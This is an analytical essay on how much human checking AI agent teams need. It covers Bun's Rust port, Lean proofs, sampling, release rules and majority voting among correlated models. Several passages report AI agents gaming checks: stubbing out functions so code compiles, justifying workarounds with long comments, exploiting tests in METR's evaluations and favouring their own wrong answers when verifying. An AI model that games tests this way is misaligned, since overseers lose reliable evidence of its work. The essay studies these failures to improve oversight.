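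The checking therefore continued well after the 11 days. On May 14, Sumner was confident enough to merge the code into the main project but not to release it. The team then ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous fuzzing, in which a program feeds Bun a stream of generated inputs and watches for failures. Each fuzzing run takes very little computing. After 100 billion runs, fuzzing had led to about 15 proposed fixes, which people reviewed. Jarred, Ciro and colleagues announced the first stable release in Rust in *Bun 1.4* (2026). It came out on August 20, more than three months after all the tests had passed.

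Gergely thinks others can repeat the port if they have an extremely robust test suite, an engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend heavily on the model (*What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, *The Pragmatic Engineer*). Many companies won't have such a test suite, but one that is replacing old accounting software can run last year's transactions through both systems and compare the ledgers, which is nearly as useful. michaellady recommends this kind of comparison for future ports, because an old program can give an answer for any input, including inputs that no test author thought of. Some of those answers will be wrong, so someone has to decide which differences are improvements. A company building its first accounting system has no old ledger to compare with, so it faces *F* in full.

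### What a proof checker settles

Mathematics has a stronger oracle in proof checkers such as Lean. A formal proof is written in a language that Lean can process, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows by its rules from what came before. The same checker works for number theory and geometry. An accepted proof also covers every case of the theorem, while a test suite covers only the cases someone chose to include.

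Suppose 64 agents prove one theorem, each contributing a lemma, a smaller result that the main proof uses. Lean checks all the lemmas and checks that the theorem follows from them. If one agent proves a lemma for positive numbers and another applies it to negative ones, the proof fails. The agents' work is tightly coupled, but nobody has to compare the lemmas pair by pair. A person has to read only the theorem and the definitions it uses, not the lemmas. Splitting the proof among more agents adds machine time, but no human reading if the theorem stays the same. Of the cases discussed here, this comes closest to one where the amount of human checking doesn't depend on *k*.

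In August 2026 OpenAI released proofs from its Astra model for ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. The release contained a 249-page manuscript and Lean versions of all ten proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no instances of "sorry", the word that makes Lean accept a step without proof. A careful reader would also run one command per theorem to list the axioms its proof relies on, since an author can introduce an unproved claim as an axiom without writing "sorry".

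Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, a point Miranda (2026) makes from experience with AI agents and Lean in *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research*. For example, the claim that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square is true and easy to prove because there are no such primes, but it is of no interest. Smaller slips are harder to spot. Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for the natural numbers, so a formula with subtraction can mean something different in Lean than in a textbook. Somebody who knows the subject has to check the statement and its definitions for such mismatches.

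The cost of checking a proof with Lean includes the work of formalizing it, even though that work comes before Lean runs. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that, for the August results, the model produced the mathematical arguments, while OpenAI's staff helped to prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. This work has to be repeated for each new proof, so it belongs with *r* more than with *F*.

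In October 2026 OpenAI published another 722 manuscripts, many of them with Lean proofs, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These are hundreds of separate tasks, so they raise throughput, *T*, but not the width of any one task. If an expert needs an hour to compare each formal statement with the intended one, a hundred formalized results take a hundred hours. Reading time grows in proportion to the number of theorems, regardless of how long the proofs are or how many agents wrote them.

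The results without Lean proofs don't have this advantage, and OpenAI warns that they could contain errors. OpenAI had the same problem in February, when it attempted ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. An expert reviewing an informal proof has to follow the argument itself, so every additional lemma is more to read, and two manuscripts that look equally finished can take very different amounts of work to check.

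### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

Lean accepts correct formal proofs and rejects incorrect ones, barring a fault in the checker. Ordinary tests sometimes pass incorrect work and fail correct work. One of Bun's tests used a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, because the Zig version ran out of memory for nested calls at that depth. The Rust version used less of that memory, so it read the file correctly and failed the test.

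The sensible response is to change the test, but such changes were disputed in the port. Sumner states that the developers skipped or deleted no tests. In May, heise online's *AI Porting* and Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* both reported complaints from critics that the developers had altered some old tests so that the Rust version would pass. Both claims can be true, since one can change a test without skipping or deleting it. Among the changes in the last 48 hours before the merge, michaellady lists one that adjusted the nesting tests to the Rust version's smaller memory use. Another reversed earlier changes to existing tests, which suggests that someone had noticed the problem.

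Adjusting the nesting test looks justified, but an agent that lowers a standard to get its code accepted makes the same kind of edit. A person therefore has to read each change to a shared test and decide whether it is justified. One careless edit affects the checking of every part that uses the test.

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real software problems to measure how well models write code, shows how common such faults can be. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its problems, the 27.6 percent of the set that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or at least 16 percent of the whole benchmark. The rate for the 138 can't be applied to the rest, because models would keep failing problems whose tests reject correct solutions. Anyone who used the benchmark before the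 audit was marking many models with the same faulty tests.

Tests can also miss some of what makes code good. METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, found in 2026 that maintainers, who decide what enters a project's code, would reject some AI-written code that had passed its tests. A patch may fix the reported fault but duplicate a function that exists elsewhere in the project, or make the next change harder. If maintainers have to read each patch for such problems, the tests save them some work per patch, but the amount of reading still grows with the number of patches.

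An agent working to pass a test may find a way to pass it without doing the job. While fixing compiler errors, the agents on the Bun port replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty ones that compiled but did nothing. The agents also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Miranda warns of cruder versions, such as writing a test that only checks that true is true, or deleting the test suite so that no test can fail.

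Cheating also makes it hard to say how often an agent succeeds. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 tasks, but exploited the test in 20 of those. Its success rate is 70 percent if those runs count as successes and 50 percent if they count as failures. If the evaluator discards them, it's 50 out of 80, or about 63 percent. METR had this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate changed with how METR scored the cheating, and METR didn't consider the figures robust. A company that uses an agent's pass rate to decide how closely to watch it also has to choose how to count runs where the agent cheated.

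### One blind spot in every part

Sharing a test also changes how its mistakes are distributed. Suppose 64 agents each write a chapter, and each chapter has a 10 percent chance of containing a certain kind of error, such as a figure in the wrong currency. The firm can check every chapter with one shared script that has a 20 percent chance of being unable to detect this error. Or it can have 64 people each write a test for one chapter, with each test having an independent 20 percent chance of the same flaw.

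On average, 1.28 errors get through either way (64 × 0.1 × 0.2). The chance that none get through is 80 percent with the shared script but only 27 percent with separate tests, since a single blind test on a faulty chapter is enough to let an error through. By this measure the shared script is better, and the firm writes it once instead of 64 times.

But when the shared script can't detect the error, it misses it in every affected chapter, more than six on average, and reports no errors. With separate tests, some of the other 63 would almost certainly catch the same kind of error in another chapter, and the firm would then know to look for it everywhere. Running the shared script again doesn't help, because it gives the same result each time.

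Real agents make this worse when they share a model or instructions, because they then tend to make the same mistake in many places. On the Bun port, the writing and reviewing agents were all copies of Claude. The reviewers saw only the changed code and none of the writer's reasoning, which probably helped them disagree with it. But although two of them reviewed every line, they still missed the assertion that dropped a step in the installed version. Miranda has models from three companies review each change, on the grounds that no single model catches everything. This avoids asking the same model twice, though models from different companies may still share some weaknesses.

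A shared test does have the advantage that it only needs to be fixed once. When the firm knows about the currency error, it can add a rule to the script and run it on all 64 chapters in a little over three hours of machine time. With separate tests, somebody would have to change all 64.

In the accounting system, a natural shared test is whether the ledger's total debits equal its total credits. The sales tax mistake from the start passes that test. The invoicing module records a sale without tax on both sides of the ledger, so the totals agree, and they would agree however many modules made similar mistakes. The company would need a different oracle, such as a few tax returns an accountant has worked out by hand from the original invoices. Preparing those returns takes more work than checking that the totals match, but the company can reuse them whenever an agent changes a module that affects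 sales tax.

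## How many outputs must be checked before the rest can be released?

An accountant can't rework every tax return by hand, but if a random sample of returns all turn out to be right, the accountant can infer that few of the others are wrong. Sampling like this is the clearest way to make the amount of checking grow more slowly than the number of outputs, because the sample size depends on the error rate someone wants to rule out and hardly at all on how many outputs there are.

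### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a publisher has a large batch of country chapters and will release it if fewer than 5 percent of them contain an error. An analyst draws *s* chapters at random and checks each one thoroughly. If a share α of the batch is faulty, each draw has a chance of 1 − α of being correct, so the chance that all *s* are correct is (1 − α)^*s*. If the analyst makes *s* large enough that

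(1 − α)^*s* ≤ δ

then a batch with an error rate of α or more would produce a clean sample with probability δ at most. With δ at 5 percent, which statisticians call 95 percent confidence, ruling out an error rate of 5 percent takes 59 clean chapters. Ruling out 1 percent takes 299, and 0.1 percent takes 2,995. A good approximation is 3/α.

Checking 59 chapters is enough for a batch of a thousand or a million, since the formula doesn't depend on batch size. Small batches need somewhat fewer, because the analyst never draws the same chapter twice.

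| Chapters in the batch | Faulty chapters to rule out (5 percent or more) | Chapters to check | Share of the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 100% |
| 64 | 4 | 33 | 52% |
| 200 | 10 | 51 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 59 | 0.006% |

The number of chapters to check never exceeds 59, so checking is sublinear. But sampling saves little work at the width of a real heat pump report. The analyst has to read all of a ten-country report and half of a 64-country one. Sampling saves much more if the publisher pools chapters from many reports. If it produces fifty ten-country reports a month, the analyst needs to check 56 of the 500 chapters, or about one per report. Pooling spreads the checking over throughput, *T*, but it only supports a claim about the month's chapters as a whole, so one client could still receive a report with several bad chapters.

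The sample has to be random, and the analyst has to recognize errors. If the analyst overlooks half of the faulty chapters in the sample, 59 apparently clean ones only rule out error rates above about 10 percent, rather than 5. The errors don't have to be independent. Agents that share a model may make the same mistake in many chapters, but the formula still holds for a finished batch because the chapters to check are chosen at random.

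Requiring a sample with no errors also rejects many good batches. If a batch has an error rate of 1 percent, a fifth of the permitted rate, a sample of 59 chapters will be error-free only 55 percent of the time. If the analyst checks 93 chapters and allows one error, the guarantee is the same and this batch passes 76 percent of the time. But the analyst has to choose the plan in advance. Someone who checks 59, finds an error and only then extends the sample to 93 gives a bad batch two chances to pass.

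Sampling may also affect what agents report, if they respond to penalties. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had one GPT-4.1 agent propose trades and another, acting as risk manager, audit some of the claims attached to them. Suppose the trader gains *V* from a false claim that goes unnoticed and loses *L* if it is caught. Ignoring the effort of writing claims, lying no longer benefits the trader once the chance of detection reaches *V*/(*V* + *L*), which is 10 percent if the penalty is nine times the gain. In their experiments, bad approvals stayed low at every audit rate tried, and minimal spot checks did about as well as full audits. This may be largely due to another rule, under which the risk manager rejected borderline proposals that came without checkable claims. Penalties also don't prevent honest mistakes, such as misreading a table.

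### When a low error rate isn't enough

An error rate is often the right standard for country chapters, since one bad chapter doesn't affect the others. But suppose the publisher refunds every faulty chapter and can't afford ten refunds. It then wants to rule out ten faulty chapters in total, however many it sells. That means checking 258 chapters in a batch of 1,000, or about 259,000 in a batch of a million. The share stays at roughly a quarter, so checking grows in proportion to the number of chapters.

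Sampling does worst when a single bad part ruins the whole. For example, an investor might use the report to pick the country with the largest market, and one inflated figure could send the money to the wrong place. If exactly one of *k* chapters is faulty, an analyst who checks *s* of them at random misses it with probability 1 − *s*/*k*. With 64 chapters, checking 32 leaves a 50 percent chance of missing the faulty one, and the analyst must check 61 to have a 95 percent chance of finding it. At that point the analyst may as well read them all, and the publisher may want several checkers to vote on each one.

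For the same reason, the owner of the accounting system can't leave half the modules unchecked, because one wrong tax module is enough to make the tax return wrong. If a small share of wrong entries is tolerable, the owner could check a sample of transactions instead. The owner would have to run each sampled transaction through all the modules involved, since the sales tax mistake doesn't show up in any single module.

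### Which answers can go out unread?

A firm can let a model pick out the answers that look safe, release those and send the rest to people to check. It then needs evidence that the model picks well. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) works out how much evidence it needs.

Their workflow has a generator, a model that proposes an answer, and a verifier, a model that scores the answer between 0 and 1 and comments on it. If the score reaches a set threshold, the firm releases the answer without human review. Otherwise, the generator revises the answer and the verifier scores it again, up to a set number of rounds. If no answer reaches the threshold by then, a human expert does the task.

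The firm has to choose the threshold and the round limit. Lowering the threshold or allowing more rounds never reduces the share of answers released, but the error rate can rise or fall. The paper's case study uses three thresholds (0.90, 0.95 and 1.00) and round limits from one to ten, which makes 30 candidate rules.

To compare the rules, the firm runs the workflow on pilot tasks. It assigns each task one of the thresholds at random, waits for an answer to pass, and asks an expert whether that answer is right. One expert label can help evaluate several rules. For example, if an answer first passes in round three, the firm would have released it at that threshold under any limit of three or more rounds.

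For each rule, the firm counts the labeled answers the rule would have released and the errors among them. An exact binomial test then gives the probability of seeing that many errors or fewer if the true error rate equaled the tolerance, α. With no errors in *s* answers, that probability is (1 − α)^*s*, so the zero-error rule is the simplest case of this test.

But with 30 candidates, an unsafe rule might pass by luck. Cho and Sun apply a correction called weighted Holm, which keeps the chance of approving even one unsafe rule below δ, which is 10 percent here. At a tolerance of 5 percent, a rule tested alone would need 45 clean answers. With the correction, 88 are always enough for a ten-round rule. The firm then uses whichever approved rule releases the most answers. If it can't approve any, experts do all the work.

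Cho and Sun tried this on 8,495 questions about financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. They set aside 1,000 questions for testing and repeated the calibration 30 times for each number of labels. On average, the workflow released 2.50 percent of the test answers with 1,000 labels and 24.17 percent with 5,000. The error rate among released answers stayed at about 1.20 percent, well below the 5 percent tolerance.

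The average share of answers released rose between those two figures because more trials had enough evidence to use a release rule, not because the AI got better. With 1,000 labels, 27 of the 30 trials released nothing, and the other three approved the rule that releases an answer if it gets a perfect score within ten rounds. With 5,000 labels, 29 trials approved that rule, which releases a quarter of the test answers. The 1.20 percent error rate is based on three wrong answers among the 250 released from the 1,000 test questions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 3.5 percent, which is still within the tolerance.

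Cho and Sun compared this with trusting the verifier when it gives high scores several rounds in a row. Requiring three or five consecutive scores of at least 0.90 or 0.95 released 77 to 87 percent of answers, but with error rates between 5.72 and 8.17 percent. Requiring consecutive perfect scores met the error tolerance but released at most 1.30 percent of answers. The 5.72 percent rate is close enough to the tolerance that the excess could be due to chance, but a firm without labels cannot tell which of these rules is safe.

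### What the labels cost

Most of the 5,000 labels went to testing rules that the firm would never use. The two lower thresholds pass far more answers, so testing them takes far more labels. By Cho and Sun's formula, only about 600 of the labels were for the perfect-score threshold, so a firm that had known to test only that threshold could have collected the same evidence with about that many.

The study doesn't show how long labeling takes, because the labels came from the benchmark's answers and a corrected grading program, with a researcher deciding the unclear cases. Running the models cost an estimated $317. If an expert needed five minutes per answer, labeling 5,000 answers would take about 417 hours.

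The number of labels needed also depends on how far the true error rate is below the tolerance. Halving that margin roughly quadruples the number. In simulations with a tolerance of 10 percent, 600 labels were enough when the error rate was five percentage points below it, but 16,300 were needed when it was one point below. Cho and Sun prove that no method can avoid this growth, even one that chooses which answers to label as it goes. On a harder set of questions, only 1.48 percent of the answers released by the perfect-score rule were wrong, yet 800 labels were never enough to approve the rule at a tolerance of 5 percent.

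The number of outputs that experts must label stays the same however many questions the firm answers later. But the approved rule still sends three quarters of the questions to people. If the firm answers 100,000 questions, its experts label 5,000 and answer 75,000. Doubling the volume doubles the second figure, so the human work still grows linearly, but at a lower rate than before.

Cho and Sun treat the models as a black box, so their method should work for a team of any width, provided an expert can judge its finished output. The number of labels needn't grow with *k*, but each label requires a check of the whole result, which costs *v(k)*. Collecting 600 labels is practical when each output is one figure from a financial report. If each output is an accounting system that takes a week to audit, 600 labels would require more than a decade of auditing.

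### A new agent needs new labels

The guarantee holds only while the generator, the verifier and the rules for running them stay the same and new tasks resemble those in the pilot. If the firm replaces its drafting agent or starts taking questions about banks instead of manufacturers, it has to collect new labels. Klein and Wieczorek list easy replacement of agents as an advantage of the hourglass, but here each replacement requires new checking.

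The number of labels needed each year can grow with the number of agents. If every agent changes twice a year and the firm needs 600 labels after each change, a team of ten needs 12,000 labels a year and a team of 64 needs 76,800. If the firm instead makes all changes on two fixed dates, it needs only 1,200 labels a year for either team, as long as no provider changes its agent between those dates. The firm can't always prevent that. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that some providers replace the model behind an existing service without notice.

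The HAL leaderboard gives an idea of what it costs to run agents through tests that already have answers. Running nine models through nine benchmarks, 21,730 attempts in all, cost about $40,000, or a little under $2 per attempt. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) puts the typical cost of evaluating one agent on the HAL benchmarks it covers at about $800. The most expensive run on a single benchmark cost $2,829.

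These dollar figures are probably too high. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) found that HAL had counted some model calls twice, which exactly doubled the reported usage in 70 of 134 runs. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error. The same audit found that a general-purpose agent appeared to be 13 points worse than a specialized one at airline customer service because the grading program had scored only about half of the general-purpose agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures. When all of them were graded, the two agents tied. So a firm can pay for every run and still compare agents wrongly because its test is faulty.

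HAL mostly ran each combination once, but an agent that succeeds at a task once may fail the next time. On one customer service benchmark, success can fall from 60 percent in a single run to 25 percent when the agent has to succeed in all eight of eight runs, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Repeating all of HAL's runs eight times would cost about $320,000.

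Ndzomga cut this cost by keeping only tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier agents had solved, which reduced the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent. The smaller set preserved the ranking of agents well, but it predicted their scores much less reliably when the software around the model changed. It can therefore help a firm choose between two agents, but it's less useful for deciding whether to release their work unread, since the better agent may still make errors in 8 percent of its answers. Reducing the computing allowed per attempt isn't a safe way to save money either, because raising that limit changes measured ability, as the UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability*.

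### Can a firm test agents one at a time?

If a team's performance followed from its members' scores, a firm could test each agent once and combine the results. Otherwise it has to test teams, and there are far too many to test them all. The consulting firm with 200 agents might have twenty candidates for each of ten roles, which allows about ten trillion teams. Even testing every pair is a lot of work. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) used 50 runs for every combination of task and pair of models. At that rate, testing each of the 200 agents alone takes 10,000 runs per task, while testing all 19,900 pairs takes almost a million.

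The evidence is mixed, but overall it suggests that individual scores aren't enough. *Compositional RL* (Feng, Tsvetkov and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a group's score fell when one model was removed. In 12 of 15 settings, the drop had no statistically significant relation to the model's score on its own, and in the other three the relation was weak. This measure may exaggerate the problem for divided work, where one agent might write the only payroll module and have no replacement. The groups in the study mostly debated, merged or routed answers to the same questions, so a strong model could look useless only because another strong model could replace it.

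*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) also found almost no relation between general ability and cooperation. Groups of ten copies of OpenAI's o3-mini reached 50 percent of the best possible result, while groups of the more capable o3 reached 17 percent. But the comparison covered only eight models, too few to rule out a fairly strong relation. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tested 32 models on mazes and found that those that did well alone did worse when paired with a copy of themselves.

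*MECoBench* (2026) found that models that did better alone at tasks in simulated physical environments also tended to do better in pairs. However, the InternVL3.5 models did well alone but badly with a partner. A firm could therefore use individual tests to discard weak models, but it would still have to test the remaining ones together.

Those trials have to include cases where something goes wrong. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in 24,851 runs. Every model passed most of the basic tasks, but scores fell by 20 to 47 points when a teammate caused a problem. A firm that tested its payroll agent only alongside reliable partners would have missed this drop.

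Firms can reduce the number of teams they test. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) profiles each model separately, then builds a team step by step based on quality and how much the models' errors overlap. Its teams did better than teams chosen on quality alone. Feng and colleagues' method of removing one model at a time takes 11 evaluations for a team of ten, whereas calculating each member's average contribution exactly would take 1,024. The consulting firm could start with its current team and try each alternative in turn, which takes 191 evaluations instead of ten trillion. This would miss any pair of agents that work well only with each other, and each evaluation would still require testing a full team of ten.

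## How much more checking does each part need when all parts must be right?

The investor who picks a market from the heat pump report needs every chapter to be right, so checking a sample isn't enough. If the chapters still don't depend on one another and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *k* are right is *p^k*. At 99 percent per chapter, a ten-chapter report has a 90 percent chance of being entirely right, but a 100-chapter report has only a 36.6 percent chance. At 95 percent per chapter, the chance for 100 chapters is 0.6 percent.

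To keep a report with *k* chapters at a reliability of *R*, each chapter's probability of error can be at most 1 − *R*^(1/*k*), which is close to (1 − *R*)/*k*. For a 95 percent target, that limit is 0.51 percent with ten chapters and about a tenth of that, 0.051 percent, with 100.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, uses the same arithmetic to estimate how often a person has to step in. In one version, the person checks whenever the chance that everything since the last check is right would otherwise fall below 80 percent. That means a check every 2 steps if each step is 90 percent likely to be right, every 22 at 99 percent and every 223 at 99.9 percent. A tenfold cut in errors therefore makes checks about ten times rarer, although Liang says better agents reduce their frequency only logarithmically. At any fixed error rate, the number of checks grows in proportion to the length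 of the job. The total work of checking does too, but only if the person catches every error at every check. A fallible checker has more chances to miss something in a longer job, so each check has to be more thorough.

The formula *p^k* assumes that chapters go wrong independently. If they don't, 100 chapters that are each right 99 percent of the time could all be right anywhere from 0 to 99 percent of the time. The figure is 99 percent if a single cause spoils every chapter together, and 0 if every report has exactly one wrong chapter. Dividing the permitted error by *k* is safe in either case, because the chance that at least one chapter is wrong can't exceed the sum of the chapters' separate chances of being wrong.

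### Why voting costs slightly more than linear

A firm can reduce the error in each part by having several agents do it and taking the majority answer. Suppose each vote is right 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and all wrong votes agree with each other, which is the worst case. One vote is wrong 10 percent of the time. A majority of three is wrong 2.8 percent of the time, of five 0.86 percent and of seven 0.27 percent. Each further pair of votes cuts the error to about a third, so a few more votes are enough to offset ten times as many parts. With a target of 95 percent for the whole:

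| Parts (*k*) | Permitted error per part | Votes per part | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51% | 7 | 70 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 11 | 1,100 |
| 1,000 | 0.0051% | 15 | 15,000 |

The general rule follows from a standard bound, which Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, applies to groups of unreliable problem solvers. If each vote is right with probability *p* above one half, a majority of *n* votes is wrong with a probability of at most e^(−2*n*(*p* − ½)²). If the whole may fail with probability δ, each part may fail with probability δ/*k*. Setting the bound equal to δ/*k* and solving for *n* gives

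*n* = ln(*k*/δ) / (2(*p* − ½)²)

The number of votes per part therefore grows with the logarithm of *k*, and the total grows as *k* log *k*. The bound overestimates the votes needed. For 100 parts, it gives about 24 votes each, but 11 are enough.

The checking needed per part keeps rising as parts are added, so total checking grows superlinearly, and Klein and Wieczorek's condition fails even though no part depends on any other. In practice the increase is small. Going from 10 parts to 1,000 roughly doubles the votes per part, and a firm would probably care more about the quality of each vote. By the same bound, each part needs 16 times as many votes when votes are right 60 percent of the time as when they are right 90 percent of the time.

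Voting checks an answer by producing it again, which is wasteful if a good test exists. A proof checker that never errs needs one run per part, so the amount of checking grows in proportion to the number of parts. For tests that can err, Aksu uses odds, the chance that an answer is right divided by the chance that it's wrong. A test that accepts 80 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones multiplies the odds of any answer it accepts by four. If an agent is right 55 percent of the time, an answer that passes five independent tests of this kind has a more than 99.9 percent chance of being right. The bound for majority voting gives about 1,400 votes for the same result.

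The number of tests per part again grows with the logarithm of *k*, but rejected answers add work. In Aksu's example with 121 parts and a 99 percent target, each part has to pass seven tests. A right answer passes all seven only 21 percent of the time, so agents have to redo a lot of correct work. This adds a factor on top of the logarithm, which Aksu calls mild. With these tests, the factor grows as about *k*^0.16 per part, so it roughly doubles when *k* rises a hundredfold.

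Watts and Sokol (2026) tried a similar scheme in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*. Several copies of a model vote on an answer, and the system generates a new one if too few approve. One test used a math problem where the user insists on a wrong answer, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with the user 62 times out of 100. If checkers were equally likely to approve every wrong answer, each tenfold cut in failures would add 3.84 times the cost of one unchecked answer. Because they approve some wrong answers more readily than others, it would add 9.91 times that cost. In a trial with six checkers, four of whom had to approve, 15.6 percent of the released answers were wrong, close to the predictions. Watts and Sokol also project a failure rate of one in a trillion for about 109 times the unchecked cost, but they based this on at most 100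 sampled answers, too few to reveal a rare wrong answer that checkers readily approve.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues built MAKER, the best-known demonstration of voting at this scale, to solve the Towers of Hanoi (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025). In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take 1,048,575 moves, and one wrong move ruins the solution. Models that wrote out the whole solution themselves began to fail at about six disks.

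MAKER gave every move to a separate agent, a fresh call to the small model GPT-4.1 mini. Each agent received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position, then returned one move and the resulting position for the next agent. The model made a mistake roughly once in a thousand steps, so without voting MAKER would almost certainly have failed within the first ten thousand steps.

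MAKER doesn't fix the number of votes in advance. It keeps asking for answers to a step until one answer leads every other by a set margin, *h*. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*h*)

With votes that are right 90 percent of the time, margins of 3, 4 and 5 are enough for 10, 100 and 1,000 parts. On average that takes about 3.7, 5.0 and 6.2 votes per part, roughly half as many as a fixed majority needs, because the system collects extra votes only where the answers differ. The required margin still grows with the logarithm of the number of parts, *s*, so Meyerson and colleagues give the total cost as order *s* ln *s*.

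The calculated margin for the million-step puzzle was three, so the system generated more than 3.1 million answers. It solved the puzzle without an error. This was a single run, but it tested the voting at each of its million steps.

Their formula also gives a lower total cost when sub-tasks are very small. When an agent takes several steps at once, its vote counts only if every step is right, so usable votes become rarer as the number of steps grows. If each step is right 99 percent of the time, giving each agent 500 steps of a million-step task would cost more than 100 times as much as giving each agent one. Splitting the same job among more agents can therefore make it cheaper to check, although the formula leaves out the cost of resending the instructions with every call.

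The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy, every position has exactly one correct next move under it, and a program can tell whether two answers match. The steps are also alike, so the team could estimate the error rate from a sample with known answers before paying for the full run. In the heat pump report, agents could vote on Poland's sales figure. They couldn't vote on the chapter's text, because two good chapters would never match word for word, and someone would have to decide whether they agreed in substance. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the execution of a known plan, and that in most real work agents would also have to make the plan. In early trials, agents had to work out for themselves how to split up multiplication problems. They solved all the five-digit problems and 95 percent of the six-digit ones.

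### When the votes are wrong together

Step 10,241 of the puzzle took 18 votes. The right move won, but two wrong moves kept getting votes for no apparent reason. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) calls MAKER's voting stochastic redundancy, meaning it relies on repeated random attempts. If the model had favored a wrong move at that step, further attempts would have made the wrong result more certain.

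Meyerson and colleagues looked for such shared errors before the full run. They ran 10,000 sampled steps twice, and no step went wrong both times. But at about one error per thousand steps, each run would have had only about ten errors, too few to rule out a modest tendency for errors to repeat. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. The system reduced these cases by discarding answers that were very long or badly formatted, both signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong.

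Voting can't make a large task reliable if all the agents make the same mistake on even a small share of parts. Suppose they do so on 1 percent of parts, and voting removes every other error. The whole task then succeeds with probability at most 0.99^*k*, which is 90 percent for ten parts, 36.6 percent for 100 and 0.004 percent for 1,000, however many votes the firm buys. The firm would do no better than with a single agent that is right on 99 percent of parts. It could not reach a 95 percent target on any task with more than five parts.

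Correlated errors don't always set such a floor. If some parts are harder but each vote on them is still right 60 percent of the time, more votes help. Aksu shows that the floor is the share of cases in which shared circumstances make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), when one model answers repeatedly, accuracy approaches the share of questions on which its most common answer is right.

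*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives a formula for the lowest error rate that voting among different models can reach. It assumes that each model has a hidden score that determines whether it errs, and that these scores are correlated. If every model is right 90 percent of the time and the correlation is 0.5, a vote among an unlimited number of models would still get 3.5 percent of parts wrong. That error rate meets a 95 percent target for a task with one part, but not for a task with two parts that must both be right.

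### How often models share mistakes

Using models from different companies has limited benefit because their errors often overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend among 130 models.

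Recent models also tend to make errors on the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority of the three would have been right about 98 percent of the time, but it was right 93.3 percent. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56.

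A common way to express this is the effective number of votes, *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), which is 1.4 for these three models. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/ρ, or about 1.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures how much independent information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate the majority will be. In their results, a group of eleven that included weaker models had 3.8 effective votes, but its majority was right only 91.5 percent of the time.

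*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were worth only about 2.2 independent votes when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. The majority was right on 72 percent of items, compared with about 94 percent if the models had erred independently. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would predict less than one. Some of those errors may be defensible, because "right" meant the most common answer among 100 people, and the sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

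Questions about law have firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but voting couldn't reveal which one.

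The same problem arises when one agent does the work and another checks it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. After adjusting for each model's general leniency, every model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. Better agents can also be harder to check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that weak models often contradict themselves, which makes their errors easier to detect, while strong models build consistent arguments on an early mistake, and checkers accept more of their errors.

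### What it takes to find a shared mistake

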